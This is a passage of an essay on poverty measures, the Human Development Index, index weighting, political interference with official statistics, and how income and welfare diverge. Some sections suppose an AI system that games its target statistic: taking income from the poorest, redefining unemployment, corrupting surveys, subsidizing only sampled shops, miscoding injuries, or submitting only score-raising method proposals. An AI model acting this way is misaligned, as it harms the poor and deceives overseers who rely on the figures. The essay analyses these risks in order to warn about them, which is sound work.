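In the last row of the table, the planner spends nothing from the budget but takes 15 from the person on 20 and uses it to lift the two richest of the poor out of poverty. The headcount falls to three, the same as if the planner had spent the budget. A planner who also had the budget could take 30 from the two poorest, add the budget of 15, and lift the person on 70 as well, leaving two people below the line.

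Bourguignon and Fields rule out taking money from the poorest by including an explicit constraint that every transfer be zero or more. They note that without it, taking from the poorest would reduce the headcount further. An AI system told only to minimize the headcount would lack this constraint unless its designers added it.

A better poverty measure solves part of the problem. When the planner takes from the poorest, the squared poverty gap rises from 0.110 to 0.135, so an optimizer minimizing it would reject the plan. The poverty gap stays at 0.185, and the Sen index falls from 0.265 to 0.228. That fall violates Sen's transfer axiom, which Sen later weakened to exempt transfers that lift someone above the poverty line.

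The squared gap has weaknesses too. Like all these measures, it ignores incomes above the line, so an optimizer could fund its transfers by taxing everyone else down to 100. All four measures also improve if the person on 20 dies. The formula itself prevents neither result, but a designer could add limits on what the system may take and stop deaths from improving the score.

Bourguignon and Fields also assume that the planner can pay any amount to any person. Few governments could do that in 1990. A ministry that paid the same grant to everyone in a poor district would have reached some of the very poorest, even if it wanted only to reduce the headcount. An AI system with access to each household's records could identify the people just below the line much more accurately. If its target was the squared gap, it could also identify the very poorest more accurately. But some of the lowest incomes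 in any data set are errors, and the system would pay the most to the people with those recorded incomes.

Measures of poverty that go beyond income still have thresholds. The United Nations Development Programme's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* covers ten indicators of health, education and living standards, and classes a household as poor if its weighted deprivations reach a third of the total. The six living-standard indicators, such as electricity and clean cooking fuel, have a weight of one eighteenth each. By this measure, 1.2 billion people across 108 countries, or 18.9% of their population, live in acute poverty. The number rose for the first time since the index began in 2010.

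Suppose a household lacks all six of these items but nothing else. It is exactly at the poverty threshold, so connecting it to electricity takes it out of poverty. A household deprived on all ten indicators would still be poor after the same connection. The index multiplies the headcount ratio by the average share of deprivations among the poor, so it falls slightly when the worse-off household is connected. But it falls six times as much when the household at the threshold is connected, because that household's other five deprivations are no longer counted either.

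### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI) combines data on several goods, as well as on many people, into one number. The economist Mahbub ul Haq, who led its creation, distrusted any measure that "values a gun several hundred times more than a bottle of milk" (Klugman and Kovacevic 2011, *Measuring Wellbeing*). The index replaces market prices with a formula that determines how much of one good makes up for the loss of another.

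UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set out the current version. Each dimension gets a score between 0 and 1:

- Health = (life expectancy − 20) / (85 − 20)
- Education = the average of expected years of schooling / 18 and mean years of schooling / 15
- Income = [ln(Y) − ln(100)] / [ln(75,000) − ln(100)]

Y is gross national income per person in dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. The logarithm, ln, makes each extra dollar count for less as income rises. Income above $75,000 adds nothing. Expected years of schooling are what a child starting school can expect to complete, and mean years are what adults have completed. The index is the geometric mean of the three scores:

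HDI = (Health × Education × Income)^(1/3)

In Benin in 2023, life expectancy was 60.8 years, expected schooling 10.4 years, mean schooling 3.2 years and income $3,806. These figures give scores of 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, and an HDI of 0.515.

Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) of a country's scores in three dimensions. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 counted the same as three scores of 0.7, because strength in two dimensions fully made up for weakness in the third. Under the geometric mean, which replaced it, the uneven country gets 0.62 and the even one still gets 0.7. Klugman and Kovacevic, who worked on the index at UNDP, argue that people need a basic level of each good to benefit from the others, since schooling is of little use to someone who is starving.

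The headline Human Development Index (HDI) is still built from national averages. UNDP also publishes an inequality-adjusted version, which reduces each dimension's score by its Atkinson index with ε set to 1. Nepal's HDI falls from 0.622 to 0.437, a loss of 29.7%, and its largest inequality is in schooling. UNDP must first add a year to everyone's schooling, because one person with none would make the geometric mean used in the adjustment zero.

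The adjusted index also can't show whether the same people are sick, unschooled and poor. If half of a country's people die young and half never attend school, the country's score is the same whether or not they are the same people. UNDP calls this the index's main disadvantage. Correcting it would take a single survey covering each person's health, schooling and income, which many countries don't have.

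Small changes in the Human Development Index (HDI) attract a lot of attention. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. India's HDI also rose by 0.001, and Makhana Mornings' *India’s Human Development Index hits 0.700, rank unchanged* (2026) reports that this moved the country into the "high human development" category for the first time. Its rank stayed at 127, and adjusting for inequality would lower its score by about 30%. India's life expectancy is 72.5 years, and adding about 12 weeks to it would raise the country's HDI by 0.001.

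### The price of a year of life

Any index that combines income with life expectancy puts a price on a year of life. To find it for the HDI, take the logarithm of the formula, which turns the product into a sum:

3 × ln(HDI) = ln(LE − 20) + ln(Education) + ln(ln(Y/100)) + a constant

LE is life expectancy. One more year of life raises the right-hand side by about 1/(LE − 20), and one more dollar of income raises it by about 1/[Y × ln(Y/100)]. Dividing the effect of the year by the effect of the dollar gives the income per person that makes up for losing one year of life expectancy:

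Price of a year = Y × ln(Y/100) / (LE − 20)

In the Human Development Index's geometric mean, the trade-off between life expectancy and income does not depend on education or on the upper limits of 85 years and $75,000. An arithmetic mean with the same limits would value an extra year of life expectancy at about 10% of income in every country.

| | Income $1,000, life expectancy 60 | Income $50,000, life expectancy 80 |
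|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean, in use since 2010 | $58 | $5,200 |
| Arithmetic mean with the same limits | $102 | $5,100 |

In the poorer country, a plan that added $70 a year to everyone's income and took a year off everyone's life would raise the HDI. A heavily polluting industry might have both effects. In a country with an average income above $75,000, such as Norway or Switzerland, any gain in life expectancy would raise the HDI, even if average income fell to $75,000.

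Martin Ravallion, then the head of development research at the World Bank, made this criticism soon after the 2010 change. He calculated in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) that the new HDI implied a value of $0.51 for a year of life in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. These values differed 17,000-fold, while average incomes differed 460-fold. The new formula had lowered the value in all but eight of 169 countries. Ravallion warned that a poor country whose health system collapsed could still improve its HDI with a little economic growth.

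The Zimbabwean figure was extreme because the country's income of about $176 was so close to the lower limit, then $163, that the logarithm was almost zero. With the present limit of $100, the same data would give a price of nearly $4. That is still only about 2% of income, compared with about 10% in the richer country above, so the pattern Ravallion objected to remains.

Schooling has the opposite problem. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) found that the index values an extra year of schooling at many times its economic return. In Benin, one more year of schooling for every adult would raise the HDI even if life expectancy fell by three years. The index also counts years in school whether or not students learn anything, so an optimizer could raise it by keeping children enrolled in bad schools.

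### What the index's defenders reply

In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez replied on behalf of the UN office that produces the index, where he was head of research. He argued that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning people's opportunities to lead lives they have reason to value, rather than welfare, and that its ratios are not prices. Income greatly expands the capabilities of people who lack food and shelter but adds very little to those of people who are already rich. This is why a year of life appears to be worth so few dollars in a poor country. Rodríguez also defended the geometric mean with the example of a country hit by an HIV epidemic, which should give health a higher priority as a result. The old formula gave health the same priority whatever had happened.

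In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) replied that Rodríguez could not both dismiss the trade-offs and praise the new formula for improving them, because how far one good can substitute for another is itself a matter of trade-offs. Ravallion agreed that the old formula was flawed but preferred a different replacement, based on work by the economist Satya Chakravarty.

Rodríguez's answer is reasonable for readers of the index, who can treat it as a rough picture of people's opportunities. The answer is weaker when the index is a target, because an optimizer would use the index's trade-off between income and life expectancy to choose among plans, whatever the index's designers believed that trade-off meant.

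*The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's formula has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produces less sensible rankings. People who publish a league table need a believable order of countries, and can tolerate strange trade-offs because no one acts on them. An optimizer working in one country would rely on those trade-offs at every step and have no use for the ranking. The HDI's thirty-six years of use in ranking countries are therefore weak evidence that it would be a safe target.

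### Where the weights come from

A composite index weights several indicators and combines them into a single score, so it can give very different situations the same score. Someone has to choose the weights, and that choice affects which situations score the same. In UNDP's new Nature Relationship Index, countries with low human development average 0.62 and those with very high human development average 0.61, but UNDP notes that their strengths differ.

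Equal weights are the most common choice, and the HDI uses them for its three dimensions. They still involve judgment, because the dimensions are equal only after statisticians have rescaled them. UNDP sets the lower limit for life expectancy at 20 because no country in the 20th century had a lower figure. If the limit were 30, the price of a year of life in the poorer country above would rise from $58 to $77. Klugman and Kovacevic point out that multiplying any dimension by a constant leaves the HDI's rankings unchanged, which is an advantage of the geometric mean, but changing a lower limit can change them. Equal weights also give no weight to anything the index leaves out, including leisure and safety.

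Other index builders calculate the weights from the data, often with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of indicators along which countries differ most. Indicators that rise and fall together get large weights. If income, schooling and electricity tend to move together while leisure varies independently, leisure gets a small weight, although nobody has argued that it matters less. Using these weights implicitly assumes that an indicator is important if it correlates with the others.

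A different data-driven method, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that maximize its score, usually within set limits. It assumes that a country does best at what it values most, so a government with good schools and overcrowded prisons is judged mainly on its schools. An optimizer working for that government could raise the score by improving the schools further and ignoring the prisons.

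Expert weights at least show who made the judgment. A typical panel divides 100 points among the indicators, and anyone who dislikes the result can ask who sat on the panel and why they chose as they did. But an expert who gives 40 points to health is usually thinking about how important health is in general, while the formula uses the points to set how many dollars make up for one year of life. Experts who saw that trade-off might change their points. A panel can also put off choosing weights, as the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP did in 2026 when it proposed 31 separate indicators and recommended developing a small number of headline measures later.

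Preference-based weights are based on what the people affected say they would choose. A survey might ask how much income they would give up to live a year longer. This makes the trade-off explicit, but researchers still have to combine the answers. If everyone would give up a tenth of a year's income, someone with $1,000 would offer $100 and someone with $50,000 would offer $5,000. Ravallion acknowledges that rich people spend more to live longer, and leaves open how much an assessment of a country's progress should reflect this.

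The unit researchers use to add up the answers can decide who benefits. For example, people in a rich district might value a year of life at $5,000, and people in a poor district at $100. If a new clinic would add a year to each patient's life in either district, a planner who counted in dollars would build it in the rich one. A planner who counted in years of life would value the clinic equally in both places, but would send $100 in cash to the poor district, where people value it as much as a year of life, rather than to the rich district, where they value it at about a week.

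## Who defines the statistics and who can change them

Besides choosing the weights for a published statistic, someone has to decide what to measure, how to define it and whether to report the result truthfully. Governments, employers and statisticians have fought over all of these decisions. This matters for AI because a system rewarded for a published number could gain by influencing any of them, and so could people who want to steer the system.

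### What to measure

Statisticians often start with records that already exist. In seventeenth-century England, the law required ships to unload by day so that customs inspectors could see the cargo. As Cobb and Rixford recount, the inspectors' records were almost the only economic statistics of the time, and writers came to treat the balance of trade as a measure of the health of the whole economy.

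Massachusetts created its Bureau of Statistics of Labor in 1869, when official agencies collected few social statistics. The bureau's first directors, Henry Oliver and George McNeill, sympathized with the labor movement. They believed that employers paid workers less than their labor was worth, and they gathered figures to prove it. Manufacturers and landlords complained about the directors' "strongly preconceived theories". In 1873, after the Labor Reform party had collapsed, the governor replaced them with Carroll Wright, who later spent twenty years as the first US Commissioner of Labor.

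Wright wanted the bureau to collect facts and avoid theories. He also argued in public that the facts would prevent labor agitation, and Cobb and Rixford call his neutrality "pseudo-objectivity". Their evidence concerns his motives and choice of method, and does not show that his figures were false. They note that the bureau's studies in the 1870s still documented how badly many workers lived.

Between 1967 and 1973, Senator Mondale introduced bills for a Council of Social Advisers, which would have given social statistics an office close to the president. He modeled it on the Council of Economic Advisers and wanted it to publish an annual social report. Some of the opposition came from social scientists. Eleanor Bernert Sheldon, who became president of the Social Science Research Council in 1972, argued that researchers understood social problems too poorly to advise on them and should first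 collect better data. That was a reasonable view of the research, but it left economists as the only social scientists with their own White House council.

Denis Johnston, who oversaw the last two federal *Social Indicators* chartbooks, later wrote that the government had abandoned the idea of a social report for a more "factual" and "neutral" presentation. With this kind of presentation, officials could keep the volumes from having any political effect without suppressing any figures.

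Some governments of poorer countries had their own reasons to resist social indicators, as the historian Stephen Macekura describes in *Whither growth?* (2019). In the 1970s many development experts began to favor measures of nutrition, literacy and infant mortality over GDP. Poorer countries were then campaigning at the United Nations for a New International Economic Order, which would have brought better prices for their exports and more control over foreign companies. Many of their leaders suspected that the new measures would draw attention away from these demands and give donors a reason to interfere. Donors could use literacy rates, for example, to question how a government ran its schools.

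### How to define it

Wright also produced one of the first official counts of the unemployed. *Out of Work* (1986), by the historian Alexander Keyssar, reports that people were claiming in 1878 that 200,000 or more workers in Massachusetts had no job. Wright asked local officials to count only men over 18 who really wanted employment, and reported fewer than 30,000. Some of the earlier claims were probably wild guesses. But Wright's definition also left out every woman and boy who had lost a job in the mills, and local officials judged who really wanted work.

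The 1930 census went to the opposite extreme and counted people before defining unemployment. It sorted those who were not at work into seven classes, and its designers hoped to add some of these up once everyone had agreed on a definition. About 2.43 million people had no job, were able to work and were looking for it. Another 760,000 had a job but were on layoff without pay. Including them raises the total by 31%, to 3.19 million. Charles Persons, the economist in charge of the count, resigned over the Census Bureau's plan to leave them out. Cobb and Rixford add that some of the classes mixed employed and unemployed people, so no later agreement could have produced a reliable total.

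A dispute in the 1990s over the American consumer price index (CPI) involved much more money. Pensions and income tax brackets rose each year with the CPI, so a lower index would cut spending and raise taxes without a vote on either. In January 1995 Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, threatened to cut off funding for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) if it did not correct the index within about a month. The Senate Finance Committee then appointed five economists, led by Michael Boskin, to study the problem.

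Their report, *Toward a More Accurate Measure of the Cost of Living* (1996), estimated that the index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. The estimate had these parts:

- 0.4 points came from substitution. The index priced a nearly fixed basket of goods, but when beef becomes expensive, people buy more chicken and lose less than the basket suggests.
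- 0.1 points came from shoppers moving to discount stores, which the index treated as if the lower prices always meant worse service.
- 0.6 points came from new and better products. The index had not yet included mobile phones, for example, and so had missed years of falling prices.

The commission calculated that this error would add more than $1 trillion to the national debt over a dozen years. The choice of index also mattered to pensioners. A pension of $1,000 a month that rises by 3% a year reaches $1,426 after twelve years, while one that rises by 1.9% reaches $1,253. The smaller pension would buy the same standard of living as the original $1,000 if the commission was right, but would leave the pensioner 12% poorer if the old index was right.

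Critics pointed out that all five members had already said in public that the index was too high. The estimate for quality, the largest part, relied heavily on judgment. But the argument about substitution was sound, and many economists who disliked the politics accepted it. Congress never imposed the correction. In 1999 the BLS adopted a formula that allows for some substitution, and it has since updated the basket more often.

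The official American poverty line also rises with the CPI. If statisticians changed the index in a way that lowered measured inflation by 1.1 percentage points, from 3% to 1.9% a year, the line after twenty years would be 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. People with incomes between the two lines would no longer be counted as poor, whether or not the new index was more accurate.

### Whether to report it truthfully

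In Argentina, officials interfered with the consumer price index. Guillermo Moreno, the commerce secretary, wanted the names of the shops where the statistics institute collected its prices. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the index, refused because the law made them confidential, and the government removed her early in 2007. For most of the next nine years, official inflation was far below the rise in the prices shoppers paid. A large part of the public debt was linked to the index, so a lower figure saved the government money.

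In *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), Alberto Cavallo measured the gap using prices that supermarkets posted on their websites. Between 2007 and 2011, these prices rose by about 20% a year in Argentina, while the official figure was about 8%. At those rates, prices would rise by about 150% in five years, but the official index would rise by only 47%. The same method gave results close to official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, so the method is unlikely to explain the gap in Argentina.

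The false index also distorted other statistics. Argentina's poverty line depended on the cost of a basket of goods, and the government reported a poverty rate of 4.7% in 2013 and then stopped publishing the rate. The government had also fined private economists for publishing their own inflation estimates, and in 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured the country over its data. A new government took office in December 2015 and rebuilt the institute, which reported in September 2016 that 32.2% of people were poor. The new figure used a different basket and followed a sharp devaluation, so falsification explains only part of the difference.

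Greece prosecuted a statistician whose figures the European Union accepted. In 2010 Andreas Georgiou became head of the new Greek statistical authority, ELSTAT, and put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP. Greek officials had forecast 3.7% in spring 2009. Prosecutors accused him of inflating the deficit. Judges cleared him of this for the third time in 2019, according to *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (Xafa, 2025).

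In a separate case, a court convicted Georgiou in 2017 of violating his duty by sending the corrected figures to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, without first putting them to a vote of ELSTAT's board (*Georgiou Requests Reopening of 'Violation of Duty' Case*, Amstat News, 2023). The European code of practice gave the head of a statistical authority "the sole responsibility for deciding on statistical methods, standards and procedures". Amstat News reports that the heads of five other national institutes supported Georgiou's reading of the code, but the court did not. He was also convicted of "simple slander", a Greek offense that covers true statements damaging to someone's reputation.

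The Greek Supreme Court annulled the slander judgment in May 2023, two months after the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the trial over the board vote was unfair. In September 2026 the Greek court annulled the conviction from that trial too, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026). Georgiou won in the end, but the time it took could deter other Greek statisticians from publishing unwelcome figures.

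At the World Bank, the pressure came from inside the organization. Its *Doing Business* report ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In 2017, while the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, a draft put China in 85th place. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired to investigate, reported in 2021 that senior leaders had pressed staff to improve China's ranking. Staff first tried changing the method, for example by including data from Hong Kong, and then altered some of the answers that went into the score. China came 78th in the published report. Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive in 2017 and head of the IMF by 2021, denied wrongdoing and kept her IMF job. The Bank ended the series in September 2021.

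### The Bureau of Labor Statistics since August 2025

On August 1, 2025, the BLS reported that American employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. President Donald Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, that day and claimed that the numbers were "rigged", as the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* records. There was no evidence for this. Revisions can be large because the bureau publishes its first estimate before all the employers in its survey have replied, then updates it over the next two months as late answers arrive.

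Mutikani (2026) reports in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the bureau, as commissioner, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the bureau in 2015, by 51 votes to 47. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change of method and that the bureau would announce it in advance.

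The bureau has kept publishing bad news. On the day of Matsumoto's confirmation, it made its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's firing. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs, and that the bureau also took 78,000 jobs off its figures for September and October. These reports are good evidence that nobody is rigging the numbers upward, because anyone doing so would be unlikely to publish them. A strong jobs report is harder to interpret, because a healthy economy and frightened officials would both produce one.

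The BLS has suffered more visibly from a lack of staff and money. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, by one estimate Mutikani cites. It has cut the sample of prices behind the CPI and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. The United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown prevented the survey. The Census Bureau has also lost many staff, and Heckman (2026), in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, reports that experts expect replacing the lost expertise to take time. A government that disliked a statistic could weaken it by cutting staff and funding, without asking anyone to lie, although the BLS's funding problems began under earlier administrations of both parties.

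### Political choices and independent statisticians

Cobb and Rixford argue that "all serious indicators work is political", because deciding what to count and how to count it means deciding what matters. The cases from Massachusetts and the 1930 census support this view. Facts alone don't determine whether a worker on layoff is unemployed, or whether a government should report on housing as often as on output.

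Statisticians who defend professional independence are usually talking about a later stage of the work. The International Statistical Institute's *ISI Statement on the Reopening of the Case Against Andreas Georgiou* supports colleagues who let only their professional ethics guide them. Erica Groshen, who ran the BLS from 2013 to 2017, drew a more useful distinction when she told Reuters that statisticians produce numbers that affect policy but "do not have a policy-influencing job". She fears that the Trump administration will ignore this distinction as it removes job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees.

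Both views can be right, because Parliament can decide that workers on layoff count as unemployed, and a statistician can then count them without caring whether the total pleases anyone. If the official who made the rule could also adjust the count, voters could not tell whether unemployment had fallen or the official had lowered the figure.

The stages are harder to separate in practice. Part of Georgiou's revision came from classifying some loss-making public enterprises as part of the government, which added their losses to the deficit. His critics said this inflated the deficit, but he was applying European accounting rules that Greece had already accepted. A broad rule still leaves hundreds of such decisions to statisticians, and many of these decisions affect the total. Independence therefore gives unelected experts some power over the result. The usual remedy is to make them publish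 their methods, as Matsumoto promised, so that outsiders can object before a new method changes the figures.

Independence also depends on people who are willing to risk their careers. In Amstat News, James Cochran concludes from Georgiou's case that institutions should protect integrity so that it doesn't take heroism. Bevacqua and Georgiou both followed the rules of their profession, and their governments punished them for it.

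### Raising the number without changing the world

An AI system with a statistic as its target would have the same options as these governments. The unemployment rate, for example, is the number of unemployed people divided by the number who are employed or unemployed. Under the current American definition, people without a job generally count as unemployed only if they are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. Suppose a town has 570 people in work and 30 who want work and are looking for it.

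| What happens | Recorded as employed | Recorded as unemployed | Unemployment rate | People who want work and have none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 570 | 30 | 5.0% | 30 |
| Ten jobseekers find work | 580 | 20 | 3.3% | 20 |
| A new rule counts only people who looked in the past week, which excludes ten jobseekers | 570 | 20 | 3.4% | 30 |
| The survey no longer reaches ten of the jobseekers | 570 | 20 | 3.4% | 30 |
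| The agency records ten jobseekers as employed | 580 | 20 | 3.3% | 30 |

A system rewarded for the published rate would gain almost exactly as much from the last three changes as from finding ten people work, and the changes would probably cost less. AI researchers call this reward tampering. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Tom Everitt and colleagues distinguish between a system that changes the rule for calculating its reward, for example by redefining unemployment, and one that corrupts the information fed into that rule, for example by interfering with the survey.

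The system could interfere with a survey without falsifying anything if it had what Moreno requested, the names of the shops. If price collectors visit one shop in twenty, a system that knew which ones could hold down recorded inflation by subsidizing prices only there, at about a twentieth of the cost of subsidizing every shop. The collectors would record real prices, but the index would be wrong because prices in the other shops would be higher. Local officials who inflate their results to win promotion have to involve people who may expose them, but a system that set subsidies for a whole country could hide this one among thousands of others.

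An AI system could also influence the BLS through ordinary technical work. The BLS already uses machine learning to assign most of the codes that describe workplace injuries in its annual survey, and its shortage of senior staff gives it good reason to automate more. If the same AI system ran a safety program and coded the injuries, small changes in how it classified borderline cases could make the program look successful. This could happen without anyone ordering it if the operators kept whichever version of the system reported fewer injuries.

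Bad changes of definition are especially hard to catch because they look similar to good ones. The Boskin commission reached 1.1 points by adding up several smaller corrections, each supported by a serious argument. An AI system asked for advice on methods could draft hundreds of equally serious proposals and submit only those that improved its score. Reviewers who judged each proposal on its merits might accept most of them, and could not see the ones the system had left out.

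Changing the definition of a statistic can also change what an AI system does. Suppose a law orders a system to reduce the number of people below the official poverty line, and only parliament can change that order. A minister who can move the line could still redirect the system without parliament's approval. If the minister lowered the line from $15,000 to $12,000, the system would stop helping a family on $13,000, even though its instructions were the same. The change could also be well meant. In 2025, the UN Statistical Commission voted to adopt new national accounts rules for measuring an economy. Once countries adopt them, the rules will also change what any system told to maximize GDP has a reason to pursue.

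A designer could prevent this by fixing the definition in advance, for example by telling the system to reduce unemployment as the BLS defined it in 2026. Neither the system nor a minister would then gain from changing the definition. But the survey and the agency would be as exposed to interference as before, which is one reason for giving statisticians legal independence. A fixed definition also goes out of date. A consumer price index frozen in 1980 would leave out mobile phones and internet service but still include typewriters, so a system told to keep the index low would be trying to hold down the prices of some goods that few people now buy.

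## How far income, health and life satisfaction have moved together

A statistic that nobody has tampered with can still be a bad target if it rises while people's lives get worse. Governments have published figures on income and health for generations, and pollsters have asked people about their happiness since the 1940s, so we have a long record of how these measures moved. Few of those governments pushed a single measure as hard as they could. If the measures often diverged even without that pressure, we could not assume that an AI optimizing one measure would also improve the others.

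### Income and a broader measure of welfare

Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, compare GDP with a measure that also covers leisure, inequality and length of life. They imagine someone who will live in a particular country but doesn't know whether their life will be rich or poor, busy or idle, long or short. They ask what fraction of American consumption this person would need in the United States to be indifferent between living there and living in, say, France. That fraction, λ, is French welfare relative to American welfare.

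In its simplest version, the formula is

ln(λ) = u × (LE − LE*)/LE* + ln(c/c*) + (v − v*) − ½(σ² − σ*²)

The starred terms are the American values. LE is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v is the value of leisure, and σ measures how unequally people consume. The term u is the value of a year of life in the country concerned, and it rises with consumption. Jones and Klenow set its level so that the rest of a 40-year-old American's life is worth $6 million. For France, u is about 4.5, so living 1% longer is worth as much as consuming 4.5% more.

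In 2007, GDP per person in France was 70.3% of the American figure. Longer French lives add 0.176 to the logarithm of this ratio, more leisure adds 0.067 and lower inequality adds 0.106, while the smaller share of output that the French consumed subtracts 0.085. Together, these adjustments add 0.264. By this measure, France reaches about 91.5% of the American level (70.3% × exp(0.264)), which closes most of the gap.

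| 2007 | GDP per person (US = 100) | Welfare (US = 100) | Life expectancy | Consumption as a share of GDP | Hours worked per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 100 | 77.8 | 85% | 836 |
| France | 70.3 | 91.5 | 80.8 | 78% | 613 |
| Singapore | 117.1 | 56.7 | 80.4 | 43% | 1,251 |
| Botswana | 25.1 | 4.3 | 52.1 | 48% | 859 |

The logarithms of welfare and GDP per person have a correlation of 0.96 across 152 countries and 0.98 across the 13 countries with detailed household surveys. Yet in those 13 countries, the median gap between the two measures is about 35%. The correlation is still high because the richest of the 13 has more than 64 times the income of the poorest. A gap of that size between the measures hardly affects a comparison between France and Malawi, but it is as large as the difference in GDP per person between France and the United States.

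The correlation also arises partly because both measures include consumption, which is the largest part of GDP in most countries and enters the welfare formula directly. Consumption varies far more between countries than lifespans or working hours do, so the same countries were almost certain to rank near the top on both measures.

Singapore's GDP per person was higher than America's, but its people worked 50% more hours and consumed less than half of what they produced. Some of the rest was investment that would raise later consumption, so the table may understate Singapore's welfare. But longer hours and high investment are two of the best-known ways to raise GDP, as Jones and Klenow point out, and a government can influence both.

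Botswana's output per person grew by 6.3% a year between 1980 and 2007, one of the fastest rates in the world. Over that period AIDS helped cut life expectancy from 60.5 years to 52.1. Welfare still grew, but only by 2.9% a year. Shorter lives lowered welfare growth by 1.1 percentage points, and a fall in the share of output that people consumed lowered it by 2.0.

The penalty for AIDS is small because the formula values lost years at the poorer country's level of u. Since u rises with consumption, a lost year counts for less in a poor country, much as it does in the Human Development Index. Jones and Klenow estimate that American welfare is 106 times Malawi's when they value the missing years at Malawi's level of u, and 796 times when they use the American level.

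Their growth figures give GDP its best support. In all nine countries with surveys from two dates, income and welfare both rose. In the seven whose surveys reached back to the 1980s or early 1990s, welfare grew by an average of 3.1% a year and income by 2.1%, mostly because people were living longer. On this evidence, GDP moved in the same direction as welfare but understated the progress. But the welfare measure omits illness, pollution, crime and political freedom, and is based on the assumption that people everywhere want the same things.

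### Shorter Americans in a growing economy

Before governments kept good health statistics, armies measured their recruits' height. Adult height depends partly on food and disease in childhood, so historians use it as a measure of health.

*Clarifications of a Puzzle* (Komlos and A'Hearn, 2019) reports that average income in the United States grew by 60% between 1820 and 1860. Yet army records show that men born around 1860 were more than an inch shorter than men born in the early 1830s. Historians call this the Antebellum Puzzle, after the period before the Civil War.

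The usual explanation is that food became expensive. The price of farm goods rose by 120% relative to other goods, and families bought more manufactures and less food. Komlos and A'Hearn cite an estimate that the output of calories fell by 11% and of protein by 18% in the 1840s alone. The gains from growth were also uneven. Wealthy families could pay the higher prices, and their children did not get shorter. Average income treats cheaper cloth as making up for more expensive milk because it is based on what buyers choose, but the children who went without milk did not make that choice.

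Some economists doubt that average height fell at all, because most of the measurements come from army volunteers. In a boom, tall and healthy men might find better work outside the army, so recruits would get shorter even if nobody else did. In *Sample-selection biases and the "industrialization puzzle"*, Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz reviewed more than 150 studies and found that declining heights appear mainly in self-selected samples.

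In *Sample-Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States*, Zimran (2018) tried to correct soldiers' height data for changes in who enlisted. Zimran linked soldiers to census records from their youth and estimated how likely each man had been to enlist. One predictor was Abraham Lincoln's share of the 1860 vote in the man's home county, which plausibly affected enlistment but not height. The correction reduced the estimated fall in average height between the birth years 1832 and 1860 from 1.29 inches to 0.64 inches. About half of the apparent decline therefore came from changes in who joined, especially after the war, when the army was a less attractive employer.

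The correction would fail if people in counties that supported Lincoln also fed their children differently in ways the census did not record. As a separate check, Komlos and A'Hearn compared men who enlisted in the same year of the war and so had faced the same choice of jobs. The men born later were shorter by 0.26 to 0.82 inches in every enlistment year except 1863, which had few recruits.

The decline in height seems to have been real but smaller. Even unchanged heights would have been surprising, given how much average income had grown. The evidence is mostly about white men, and *A Post Bellum Paradox* (2024) cautions that women and nonwhite men may not have had the same experience. Heights began to recover in the later nineteenth century, as food became cheaper and cities built sewers, but that was too late for people who had grown up in the 1840s and 1850s.

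### Deaths among Americans without a degree

Income and health diverged more recently in the United States, which has complete death records. Between 2010 and 2019, American GDP per person grew by about 15% after inflation. Case and Deaton (2023), in *Accounting for the Widening Mortality Gap between American Adults*, calculated how many more years a 25-year-old could expect to live at each year's death rates. For the roughly two thirds of adults without a four-year college degree, that figure peaked in 2010 and then declined. For graduates, it kept rising until the pandemic, and it would rank just below Japan's in a comparison of countries.

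The gap in life expectancy between people with and without a degree was 2.6 years in 1992, 6.3 in 2019 and 8.5 in 2021. Case and Deaton call deaths from drug overdoses, suicide and alcoholic liver disease "deaths of despair". These deaths rose mostly among people without a degree. When Case and Deaton hold the rate of these deaths at its 1992 level, the decline in that group's life expectancy between 2010 and the pandemic almost disappears.

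Deaths of despair account for about a fifth of the widening gap in death rates between graduates and non-graduates. Among people aged 25 to 84, the age-adjusted gap grew by 234 annual deaths per 100,000 between 1992 and 2019. Deaths of despair contributed 49 of these, while cancer, heart disease and chronic lung disease together contributed 100. Deaths from cancer and heart disease fell in both groups, but faster among graduates.

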